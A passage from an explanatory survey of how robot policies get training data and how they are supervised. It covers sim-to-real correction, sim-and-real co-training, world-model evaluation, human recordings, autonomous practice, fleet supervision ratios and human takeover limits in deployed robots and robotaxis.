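| Push the tabletop into a corner | 10% | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Grasp a table leg | 35% | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 0% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 0% | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Randomisation raised the average from 11% to 36%, and TRANSIC's corrections raised it to 81%. In the grasping task, HG-DAgger did worse than randomisation alone. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because HG-DAgger retrains the original policy on a small set of corrections and overwrites what it learned in simulation. TRANSIC avoids this by keeping the corrections separate. Removing its gate lowered the success rate for screwing in the leg from 85% to 55%.

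People corrected the robot in only about 20% of steps and recorded only 227 attempts across the four tasks. Policies trained on a similar amount of real data without simulation succeeded in less than a quarter of trials on average. But to collect the corrections, someone still had to supervise a physical robot running a policy that mostly failed, and Jiang and colleagues warn that such a policy can move unsafely. The method also needed real data before the corrections began. The student trained on matched pairs of real and simulated 3D scenes, and average success dropped to 55% without these pairs.

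### Mixing simulated and real data

A developer can instead train one policy on both kinds of data from the start, which roboticists call co-training. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise

L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the behaviour cloning losses on the simulated and real demonstrations and α is the weight on simulation. They collected only 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. For the simulated data, they recorded some demonstrations in the simulator and multiplied them with a program called MimicGen, which moves the objects and adapts the hand's path to match. If T_hand is the hand's recorded position and orientation, T_old the object's in the recording and T_new the object's in the new scene, the new hand pose is

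T_new × T_old⁻¹ × T_hand

This keeps the hand in the same place relative to the object. The program then runs the new movement in the simulator and keeps it only if it succeeds.

| Task | Real data only | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object from counter to sink | 44% | 72% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% |
| Close a cabinet door | 10% | 100% |
| Move a cup | 65% | 85% |
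| Put a milk carton on a shelf | 50% | 80% |
| Pour a ball from a cup | 65% | 90% |

The average rose from 45.3% to 83.2%. Without the door task, the gain is about 27 percentage points instead of 38. Simulated data made earlier for other purposes also helped on every task, though most of it covered different activities. A policy trained without real examples of objects in the middle of the work area did better there if its training included simulated ones. For the cup, success rose from 43% to 100%.

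The best training mixture for moving the cup was 99% simulated samples and 1% real ones. With a smaller share of real samples, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. Success also fell from 95% to 70% when the simulator used its default camera position instead of one close to the real camera's.

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how accurate the simulation has to be. In October, they reported an experiment in which a robotic hand picked objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by colour. With 100 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 52% of trials. Adding about 1,500 demonstrations, adapted from human movements and generated in a carefully calibrated simulation, raised this to 86%. With an uncalibrated simulation and movements from a planner, the success rate was about 58%. Calibration contributed 18 percentage points to the difference, and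 human-like movement contributed 10.

Liu and colleagues also used simulated data to train their company's pretrained model. With 100 real demonstrations and data from the calibrated simulation, the model succeeded in 90% of trials, at least matching the same model trained on 1,000 real demonstrations. That would cut the real data needed by a factor of ten, but the result comes from one task with 50 trials per policy, and they caution that many of the differences they report could be due to chance. Calibration also requires access to the real robot, since they had to measure its cameras, the objects' masses and the response of its motors.

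One trial suggests how the simulated data helps. The robot approached an object as a human operator would, missed it, and then chased it down the belt with the fast, direct movement typical of the simulated planner. The operators' failed attempts had been discarded, so the real data contained few examples of this kind of recovery. Simulation can therefore supply some situations that demonstrations leave out, without anyone running a poor policy on a physical robot.

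Researchers don't yet understand co-training on simulated and real data well. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a balance in how the model represents the two kinds of data. The representations must be similar enough for skills to transfer, but different enough for the model to adjust its actions to the real world. In *Point Bridge* (2026), where the policy represents objects as sets of 3D points, adding 45 real demonstrations to the simulated ones improved results by up to 30%, while mixing ordinary images gave inconsistent results. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) found that more simulated data raised one type of policy's success rate from 60% to 80% on one difficult task and from 30% to 50% on another. A second type of policy never succeeded at either task with any mixture.

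### Optimists and sceptics

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 study, told Understanding AI that his team was betting on large amounts of diversity to overcome the sim-to-real gap. Deepak Pathak of Skild goes further, arguing that a model trained to adapt to enough different simulated worlds and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world, because the real world is just one more variation. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawed the robot's legs in half. Such a policy can detect that a cup is slipping and press harder, so it doesn't need one cautious grip for every cup.

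In *Zero-HLM* (October 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues used simulated data to train a humanoid to walk and handle objects in the same job. They scanned rooms with a smartphone, rebuilt them in a simulator, and turned 45 demonstrations recorded there into 4,800. When a simulated robot stopped in slightly the wrong place, the program moved the furniture to fit the robot's position, which saved attempts that would otherwise have failed. A policy trained only on this data completed 66.7% of attempts at three long tasks on a physical robot, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations. Generating the data was 1.8 times as fast as collecting real demonstrations, but the team still needed access to the real rooms to scan them.

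Most of the experts interviewed by Understanding AI were less optimistic about simulation. Even the successful studies give some support to their view. Maddukuri and colleagues say that soft objects and liquids are still hard to simulate accurately, and their pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. Ai2 left out insertion, cloth, rope and food. Inserting the table leg was also TRANSIC's weakest task, even after 489 corrections. However, some developers do train with simulated clothes, as ClothDojo does.

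Simulation seems able to replace real data for picking up and moving rigid objects, where policies trained in simulation can now match or beat those trained on real data. For tasks that depend on precise contact, the evidence so far favours real data, but this is also the most dangerous data to collect. A simulation can teach an arm to bring a knife close to someone's hand, but it is much less reliable at predicting how hard the person will pull on the handle.

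### Testing policies in generated video

A world model is a simulator that learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after each action, instead of calculating forces. Developers don't have to build the scene or write down how cloth folds. They can use the model to train a policy or to test a finished one in scenes that would be dangerous to set up.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a test of this kind for a robot with two arms. The researchers took Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. A test of a dangerous scene has five steps:

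1. An image editor adds a hazard, such as a pair of scissors, to a photograph from the robot's overhead camera.
2. A second version of Veo generates matching images for the robot's other three cameras.
3. The policy receives the images and an instruction, and outputs its next movements.
4. Veo generates video of what the cameras would show as the robot moves, and the policy chooses its next movements from that video. This continues for eight seconds.
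5. A person watches the video and judges the result.

In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way. They chose situations in which the danger depends on how the robot moves, because a filter can reject an obviously dangerous instruction without any video.

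A world model's prediction of danger is useful even if the model is often wrong, because a developer can check it with a dummy hand. A prediction of safety is much less useful, because the model may have missed a danger. The Veo study gives examples of dangers it found but doesn't measure how many it missed.

### How well the predictions match reality

DeepMind also compared ordinary predictions with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. Across eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower one policy's success rate most. Unfamiliar toys nearby mattered least, a new background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success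 rates.

Researchers often report this kind of correlation, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses it as a key measure of a world model's quality. It shows whether a model can tell better policies from worse ones, but not whether its success rates are right. If three policies really succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and the model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1. DeepMind also used a measure of ranking errors,

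MMRV = (1/n) × Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j|

where n is the number of policies, R_i is the real success rate of policy *i*, and the maximum covers only the policies *j* that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to *i*. A value of 0.06, which the model achieved for the changed scenes, means that the worst ranking mistakes involved differences of about 6 percentage points on average. This measure also ignores predictions that are too high or too low for every policy.

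Other models predict too much success, which is more dangerous. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were on a physical robot, though each policy had only five real attempts per task. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's unsupervised play, reports a correlation of 0.88 and a realistic mix of failures, while the comparison models sometimes showed successes that did not happen in reality. Baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) generated successful endings after the gripper had missed the object. Its improved model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. An error of 7 points is acceptable for choosing between a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time, but far too large for confirming that a robot injures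 someone less than once in 1,000 attempts.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies with 90 sessions each. However, the world model received each session's action sequence in advance, so the test didn't measure how a policy would react to the generated images. A developer has to run the policy first to get such a sequence.

A model can also predict the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with two physics simulators and a physical humanoid. In one example, the robot grasps a cloth and drops it, but the world model shows it reaching for the basket instead. Both attempts fail, but a developer who trusted the video would try to improve the robot's planning when the problem is its grip. In one of the simulators, the models' estimates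 of how often each type of failure occurs were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven models, including the one that best predicted overall success, were poor at predicting the stage of the task at which different policies fail.

The most worrying result for safety is that when small changes, such as moving the basket a little, made a policy fail, the models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2% of comparisons. A policy could therefore pass a test in generated video and still fail in a kitchen where the basket is slightly further away.

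### Failures as training data for world models

One way to correct a world model that predicts success too often is to add failures to its training data. *ProWorld* (2026) collected failed attempts in a physics simulator, which is safe but reintroduces the simulator's errors about contact. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model predicts touch as well as images, ran policies with some randomness on a physical robot, because a model that evaluates imperfect policies must be trained on the states they reach. This second method still requires a real robot to make mistakes, even though the model is meant to make testing safe.

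*World Models Dream of Success* reports that training a world model on failures helped it detect them. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the share of failures it could detect rose from 53% to 70%, with false alarms allowed in 10% of successful attempts. The test attempts were also in the training data, so the improvement on new ones may be smaller. However, when the robot used the model to choose the best of several possible actions, its success rate did not clearly improve.

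Accidents that involve people remain hard to stage. Veo could show a gripper touching a hand, probably because the web videos it was trained on include hands, children and scissors. This does not establish that it can predict how a startled person would react.

### Recordings of people

Recordings show real people handling real objects, including the cloth, food and liquids that simulators struggle with. The recording devices differ in how close they bring the person to the robot:

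- A head camera films what the wearer's hands do. It is cheap and barely gets in the way, but software has to estimate the position of the fingers, which objects often hide.
- Gloves measure the fingers directly. Some companies use exoskeletons that force the wearer to move in a robot-like way, according to Understanding AI.
- A handheld gripper has fingers like the robot's and records its own path and opening. The person can only do what such a gripper can do.

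Turning these recordings into robot actions is difficult because human and robot bodies differ. A person might pick up a plate by sliding four fingers underneath and putting a thumb on top. A robot with two flat fingers has to grip the plate some other way, and the recording doesn't show how. Having the person use a handheld gripper solves this problem, but the robot's arm still differs from the person's. The software has to find joint angles that put the robot's gripper where the person's was, and such angles may not exist if the person leaned across the table. The images also differ, because a policy trained on pictures of human hands will receive pictures of a metal gripper when it runs.

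The lack of force data is a bigger problem for safety. For a stiff arm, a one-centimetre error in the target position can add several newtons of force. If a camera locates a hand only to within a centimetre, a light touch and a firm push look the same in the recording. Pressure sensors in a glove can help, but they measure the force on a soft human fingertip, and a hard gripper applying the same force may break a glass or let it slip.

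Simulation and human recordings have somewhat complementary weaknesses. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) combines simulation, which supplies actions the robot can carry out, with recordings of people, which supply images of real scenes. The policy trains on both and then on a small set of real robot demonstrations. This improved results on four two-arm tasks, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The last stage still requires a robot, so the study supports using recordings to reduce, but not eliminate, the need for robot data.

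Other results support this. In the *Pixel-UMI* experiments, a policy trained on human demonstrations made little progress on its tasks until it also learned from corrections on the robot. Generalist pretrained its model without robot data but still used some for each task. The model's high success rates suggest that human recordings are useful for training, but the company hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

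### From operating robots to wearing devices

The main reason for recording people is the low cost, since a head camera can go wherever a worker goes. The Ai2 researchers object that data from handheld grippers still grows only as fast as the number of hours people work, whereas a simulator can produce more data with more computers. Teleoperation requires the same hours of work, and a robot as well.

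China has invested in both methods. Potter describes large data factories where people do nothing but teleoperate robots. On a trip to China in spring 2026, Understanding AI's reporter watched men in virtual reality headsets make humanoids open fridges, sweep up rubbish and move pillows. But the balance may be changing. Xiaomi has about 14 times as many hours from handheld grippers as from robots in homes. It still trains on the robot data after pretraining, so the cheaper gripper recordings have only partly replaced it. Xiaomi is only one company, and its totals may not be representative of the rest of the country.

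Wearable devices move data collection out of factories into places where people live and work, which creates a privacy problem that simulation mostly avoids. A camera on a cleaner's cap records letters, medicines, screens and the layout of the home. Blurring faces keeps visitors from being recognized in the video but leaves these details visible, and a developer can't remove the scene without destroying the training data. The person who agrees to the recording may have flatmates who were never told about it, or may be an employee who can't easily refuse. Scanning a home to build a simulation, as Yang and colleagues did with their rooms, captures many of the same details, but it takes one visit instead of months of filming.

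## Collecting data with little supervision

Every hour of recordings of people takes an hour of somebody's time. A physical robot that practised overnight in an empty room would avoid most of that cost, and its data would contain real friction and real robot commands. But it would need four things that people normally provide:

- a policy that already succeeds some of the time
- a success detector, which is a program that decides whether each attempt worked
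- a way to reset the scene for the next attempt
- protection from irreversible states, such as a cup on the floor where the arm can't reach it

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested how hard these are to provide and how useful the resulting data is. They studied autonomous imitation learning, in which a policy trained on human demonstrations attempts the task repeatedly, the detector picks out the successes, and a new policy trains on the demonstrations and successes together.

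### Socks and oven mitts

The researchers wanted a useful household task. Folding laundry was too hard, so they tried folding one sock in half. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30% of the time.

Detecting success was the bigger problem. Rules based on the sock's shape and area were wrong about 20% of the time. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts was still wrong about 15% of the time. The robot often folded the sock twice, into a Z, which is hard to distinguish from a correct fold without depth information.

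When most attempts fail, a success detector with a 15% error rate labels many failures as successes. Suppose it misjudges 15% of successes and 15% of failures. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, it accepts about 26 successes and 10 or 11 failures, so about 29% of the accepted attempts are failures. If only 5 succeed, about three quarters of the accepted attempts are failures.

A shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction did not solve the problem. Mirchandani and colleagues switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook by its loop. The program then only had to check the colour of certain pixels at the hook. This worked almost perfectly, but the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day. It recovered after the mitt lay still for several hours, so they suspect that constant handling had bent the mitt out of shape. A developer who had retrained the policy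 that afternoon might have blamed the new version for the decline.

About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach. The researchers tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. Without the string, a robot making one attempt a minute would have to stop after 100 minutes on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of running for a full eight-hour night. An even chance would require a failure rate of about one in 700 attempts.

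### What the extra data was worth

Mirchandani and colleagues avoided these problems in their main experiments by using rigid objects. They chose two physical tasks and five simulated ones, and ran over 10,000 real-world evaluations and more than 100 hours of autonomous collection. The table shows success rates, with the number of human demonstrations in brackets.

| Task | Fewer demonstrations | The same, plus some autonomous successes | The same, plus many autonomous successes | More demonstrations, no autonomous data |
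|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a roll of tape (physical) | 44% (20) | 55% | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Put a nut on a peg (physical) | 44% (50) | 58% | 64% | 53% (100) |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 15.5% (10) | 22% | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
| Put soup in a basket | 16.5% (2) | 33.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
| Put a book in a caddy | 40.5% (2) | 30.5% | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
| Stack bowls | 50.5% (2) | 59.5% | 54% | 83% (5) |
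| Put a mug on a plate | 58% (2) | 80% | 82.5% | 79% (5) |

On average, autonomous data added about 10 percentage points, and collecting many successes rather than some made almost no difference. The extra demonstrations added about 25 points, even though four of the simulated tasks had only three each. Autonomous data did better than extra demonstrations with the mug and the physical nut, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that collecting a few more human demonstrations is usually a better use of effort.

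Further rounds of collection usually didn't help much. The tape policy's success rate rose from 44% to 55% after one round, then fell to 50% after the second. The soup policy was an exception, reaching 78% after three rounds. After three rounds, one square-nut policy moved the nut in every trial, up from 67.5%, but its success at the full task fell from 44.5% to 35%. The researchers suspect that small changes in the robot's movements mattered most at the peg.

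This is partly because keeping only successes gives the policy more examples of what it can already do. In the two physical tasks, paths varied less in the autonomous recordings than in the human ones. New human demonstrations helped most when they began from positions where the policy had failed. Autonomous successes were also more useful when they came from unfamiliar conditions. After the researchers added 50 successes with a different roll of tape, the policy's success rate with that roll rose from 27% to 51%.

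These policies each learned a single task from scratch, and the researchers caution that results might differ with pretrained models or when learning several tasks at once. RECAP's pretrained policy has since improved considerably from its own attempts, but people still reset the scenes and marked which attempts succeeded.

### Cheaper resets and success checks

A robot can avoid separate resets by practising tasks that undo each other. After putting a toy pineapple on a shelf, for example, it can practise taking the toy down. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites earlier work in which a robotic hand trained this way for over 60 hours without human resets.

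*Tether* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) applies the idea to several household objects on a table. The robot starts with ten demonstrations per task. It finds points in the current scene that match those in a demonstration, such as the edge of a bowl, and adjusts the recorded movement to fit them. A vision-language model chooses the next task, favouring those with few successes, and judges the result by comparing images from before and after the attempt. If the robot drops a pineapple on the table, the model can pick a task that starts with the pineapple there.

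In 26 hours, the robot collected over 1,000 successful attempts. People stepped in five times, for about a minute in total. Policies trained on this data reached success rates competitive with those of policies trained on human demonstrations, a much better result than Mirchandani and colleagues obtained. The success checks were almost always right, but the objects were in plain view of several cameras, and a folded sock would have been harder to check.

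AI agents can also build the success detector and the reset. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures for each task. The agents wrote the detector, the reset and the safety limits, and people assessed their work before practice began. For threading a zip tie, the detector uses two camera views to prevent false positives. If the robot crosses a safety limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets.

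The agents then improved the policies without human help, reaching 99% success on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. The robot was allowed up to eight tries, so the figure includes recovery from mistakes. In pin insertion, eight robots reached near-perfect success in about 40 minutes, while one robot took more than an hour and a half. However, each of the eight robots was active for less of the time because its agent spent longer summarising what the other agents had done. Developers can now automate much of the preparation that Mirchandani and colleagues did by hand, at least for tasks whose results are easy to see.

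A reset also needs its own check. Suppose the robot has to put a cup in a rack, but the last reset failed and the cup is still in the rack. A detector that looks only at the final image will record a success even if the arm never touched the cup. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore recommends confirming the starting state before every attempt.

### Keeping the failures

*PlayWorld* does without a success detector during collection because it trains a world model instead of a policy. If the gripper misses a carrot, the recording is a poor example for a policy to imitate, but it still accurately shows what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place. A failed reset doesn't harm this training either, because it only changes the next attempt's starting position.

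Given an image of the table, a vision-language model proposes a short task, such as putting the carrot in the bowl, and a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) attempts it. The vision-language model varies the wording of its instructions so that the robot records more kinds of contact. The VLA may behave quite differently when told to "slide the carrot near the beige container" than when given the usual instruction.

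The system has two main safeguards. Limits on each joint prevent drastic movements. The vision-language model also checks whether any object has left a square marked with tape and, if so, has the robot move it back towards the centre before trying anything else. With these safeguards, the robot ran for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. They suit a table with a soft toy, some blocks and a towel, but would not protect fragile objects or people.

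The researchers compared world models trained on six hours of this play with models trained on six hours of human demonstrations. They used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so lower scores are better. The two scored almost the same on successful attempts (0.082 with play and 0.084 with demonstrations), but the models trained on play did better on missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080) and slipping objects (0.078 versus 0.090). Training on thirty hours of play reduced the slipping score to 0.072, while models trained on demonstrations gained little from more data.

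They then used the world model to improve policies that had started with ten or fewer demonstrations. In tests of two tasks, with 20 trials per version, RL inside the model raised the success rate on a physical robot by up to 65%. Training for too long made the policies worse in reality because they learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so a developer still has to run physical tests to know when to stop.

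These results are compatible with the negative ones from Mirchandani and colleagues, because autonomous attempts can be poor data for imitation and still be good data for learning how objects behave. But *PlayWorld* does not show that autonomous play improves a policy more than spending the same human effort on demonstrations would. Its policies started with so few demonstrations that several more might have helped a great deal.

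### One person for many robots

Even a reliable reset fails sometimes, and in a large fleet the failures add up. Suppose 20 robots each make one attempt a minute and 1% of resets fail. That gives

20 × 60 × 0.01 = 12 calls an hour

If 20 robots each reset once a minute and 1% of resets fail, a person gets 12 calls an hour. At three minutes a call, that is 36 minutes of work. If 3% fail, there are 36 calls and 108 minutes of work, which is too much for one person, so stopped robots have to wait. One person can handle at most 20 calls an hour, so only about 11 of the 20 robots will be running at any time.

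More generally, if each robot makes r attempts a minute, a share p of resets fail and each repair takes t minutes, one person can keep up with at most

N = 1 / (r × p × t)

robots. This is 33 robots at a failure rate of 1% and 11 at 3%. In practice the number is lower, because calls sometimes overlap and the person has to walk between robots. Liang and colleagues needed help in only 0.26% of attempts, for about 12 seconds each time. At that rate, the 20 robots would need less than a minute of help an hour.

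Supervision also takes more than repair time. Each AutoRT supervisor had to keep their robots in sight and looked after only three to five mobile robots. A person who waits a long time between calls may also stop paying attention.

People can also use their time to teach the robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few people between repairs and teaching when N robots share one policy and M people can each help one robot at a time. They measure the result by the return on human effort, which is the expected value of

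(M/N) × R / (1 + H)

where R is the total reward earned by all the robots and H is the total time people spend helping. The 1 avoids division by zero when nobody helps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 5,000 tasks, earning one point for each, and use 99 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 100 = 5. With half as much help, it would be about 9.9. The measure has no separate penalty for damage, so a robot that breaks a plate lowers the return only through lost tasks and the time a person spends on the reset.

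Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends available people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid frequent switching. The version that Hoque and colleagues propose helps stopped robots first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of a failure that would need a reset. Early in training, however, it leaves stopped robots waiting, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fail again and people are more useful teaching.

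The tests used 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a hand turning a cube. The proposed method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the methods it was compared with. However, much of the benefit seems to come from teaching the robots at all rather than from choosing which ones to teach. When the trained policies ran without further teaching, the humanoids completed 771 walks with the proposed method and 746 when the program had assigned help at random. Without any teaching during practice, they completed none. On the cube task, random assignment led to 7,360 successes, compared with 6,033 for the proposed method.

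The choice of robot made more difference to failures. The four-legged robots needed 64 resets after training with the proposed method and 232 after training with random assignment. The humanoids needed 289 and 340, respectively. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding accidents may therefore gain more from careful allocation than one who cares mainly about output.

With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort for these tasks, and 50 achieved little more than 25. In a physical test with four arms pushing cubes and two people helping, the proposed method did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues point out that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so an uncertain policy doesn't always need help. Their model assumes that people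 understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay, which makes its supervision ratios optimistic for a real workplace.

### Recording why an attempt stopped

When nobody is watching an attempt, the log may be the only evidence of why it ended. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* recommends distinguishing four causes, because each means something different for training.

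| What ended the attempt | Example | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own abort | The robot can't find the cup and gives up | Whether the policy recognises its limits |
| A safety-system stop | The force on a plate passes a limit | The action was unsafe, or the limit is too strict |
| A human emergency stop | Somebody sees a glass about to fall | The policy made a mistake that the safety system may have missed |
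| An equipment fault | A camera cable comes loose | Usually nothing about the policy's action |

Suppose a loose cable stops the arm whenever it reaches left. If the log records these stops as human interventions, a method such as RLIF will penalise the policy for reaching left, although nothing was wrong with the movement. If the log records them as safety stops, the developer may tighten a limit that was already working.

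Confusing the causes of stops also distorts the safety record. If a robot's safety stops fall from 50 a week to 10 while the policy's own aborts rise from 10 to 50, the policy may have learned to recognise danger earlier. A log with a single category for stops would show 60 a week both before and after the change.

The monograph also recommends saving the policy's original output, the command after safety filtering, and the robot's movement. A developer who has only a record of the movement could mistake the filter's safe action for the policy's choice, and could then remove a filter that the robot still needs. The log should also include the versions of the policy and the success detector. If someone later discovers that the detector accepted Z-shaped folds, the developer can find the affected recordings and relabel them.

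## Human oversight of deployed robots

Developers can learn from a log why an attempt stopped, but once a robot works near people, a person or an automatic system must also be able to stop it before it harms anyone. Developers usually limit the danger by deploying robots in stages and reducing supervision as evidence of safety accumulates.

### From the fence to the street

At first, the robot works behind a fence or does one narrow job, so its failures mostly just break parts. During this stage, the developer records many attempts at the same task, measures the failure rate and tests the emergency stop. Next, the robot works among people while a supervisor watches, and the developer collects corrections, near misses and the first records of how people behave around it. Finally, the robot works in more places with less supervision, where it encounters events too rare to have appeared earlier.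 The results of each stage should justify moving to the next, though by the 3/n rule, n independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, under the conditions tested.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério et al., 2026) describes a supervised stage for a humanoid that restocks crisps on a supermarket shelf. An operator steps in when the robot fails, and the researchers retrain it with a version of RECAP, starting from the same pretrained model each time so that errors don't build up. Performance still began to degrade after repeated rounds, as the robot's own attempts came to dominate the data. So a later stage can produce more data than an earlier one and still make the robot perform worse.

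Tesla's robotaxis in Austin started with safety monitors on board, and in 2026 the company began offering rides there in the Cybercab, a driverless model. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, soon opened an investigation, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of service. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the distance driven, how severe the crashes were and who caused them.

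The robotics company 1X is putting its humanoid, NEO, straight into homes. According to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), NEO costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and operators will control it at first. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that the robot was already on sale in October and that a person in a virtual reality headset does the work. A home is one of the hardest places for a robot to work, and human control lets 1X start there before the robot's policy is ready.

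### What companies disclose

American operators of driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA. Until May 2026, Tesla was the only one that withheld every crash description, calling them confidential business information. It then released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concludes that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so secrecy had made Tesla's record look worse than it was.

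The descriptions also revealed crashes that remote operators caused. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists three, including one that Tesla reported later. In July 2025, an operator drove a stuck car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May, a third drove a car into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour while helping it out of a dead end in Houston, where Tesla had only three active vehicles.

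Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but an intervention that went well would not appear in a crash report. An outsider would need the total number of interventions to calculate how often remote driving goes wrong, and Tesla and its competitors all keep that number secret. Home robots have no public crash record of this kind, so a buyer of NEO has even less information.

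### How far a robot travels before a person stops it

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who resume control when an automated car asks them to. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. One analysis it cites, of 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

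Slow drivers often need far longer than the average to take over. More warning helps up to a point, but a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The drivers were responding to a request, so these figures underestimate the time needed by a robot supervisor who has no alarm and must notice the problem first.

If a robot moves at speed v, the brakes start after a delay t, and the robot then slows at a constant rate a, it travels

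d = v × t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. Take a wheeled robot in a kitchen that can slow by 2 metres per second every second. The table uses the two average takeover times, an assumed delay of 0.1 seconds for an automatic stop, and an assumed network delay of 0.25 seconds in each direction.

| What stops the robot | Delay | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic system | 0.1 s | 4 cm | 35 cm |
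| A person on site, real-car average | 1.14 s | 30 cm | 1.39 m |
| A person on site, average across studies | 2.72 s | 70 cm | 2.97 m |
| The same person working remotely | 3.22 s | 82 cm | 3.47 m |

A robot that must stop within a metre can move at up to 1.8 metres per second with the automatic system, but only about 0.3 with the remote supervisor.

A supervisor can catch mistakes that are slow and visible, especially if the robot pauses before acting. People can also recognise hazards that nobody programmed a filter to detect, such as a robot carrying peanuts towards a guest with an allergy. But they can rarely stop a sudden swing of the arm, and they can't see how hard a gripper is squeezing a glass, so those hazards need automatic limits.

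### Attention

Watching a machine that rarely fails is tiring, and psychologists call the resulting loss of attention a vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, explain that partial automation on a motorway demands so little of drivers that they become less able to respond to threats. The *Preface to the Special Issue* of a journal on driver monitoring describes an experiment with four car models in which vigilance fell further under partial automation than in manual driving. The size of the effect varied from car to car, so a car's design seems to affect how much vigilance falls.

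Supervisors can become less attentive as robots improve, which offsets some of the gain in safety. Suppose a robot makes one dangerous mistake per 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of these mistakes, so one per 1,000 hours gets through. If the developer makes the robot ten times safer, but the supervisor grows bored and catches only half of the mistakes, one per 2,000 hours gets through. The robot and supervisor together are then only twice as safe as before.

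If a robot can request help, its supervisor no longer has to watch it all the time. But Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's uncertainty is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation, and that a robot that asks too often can overwhelm its operators.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

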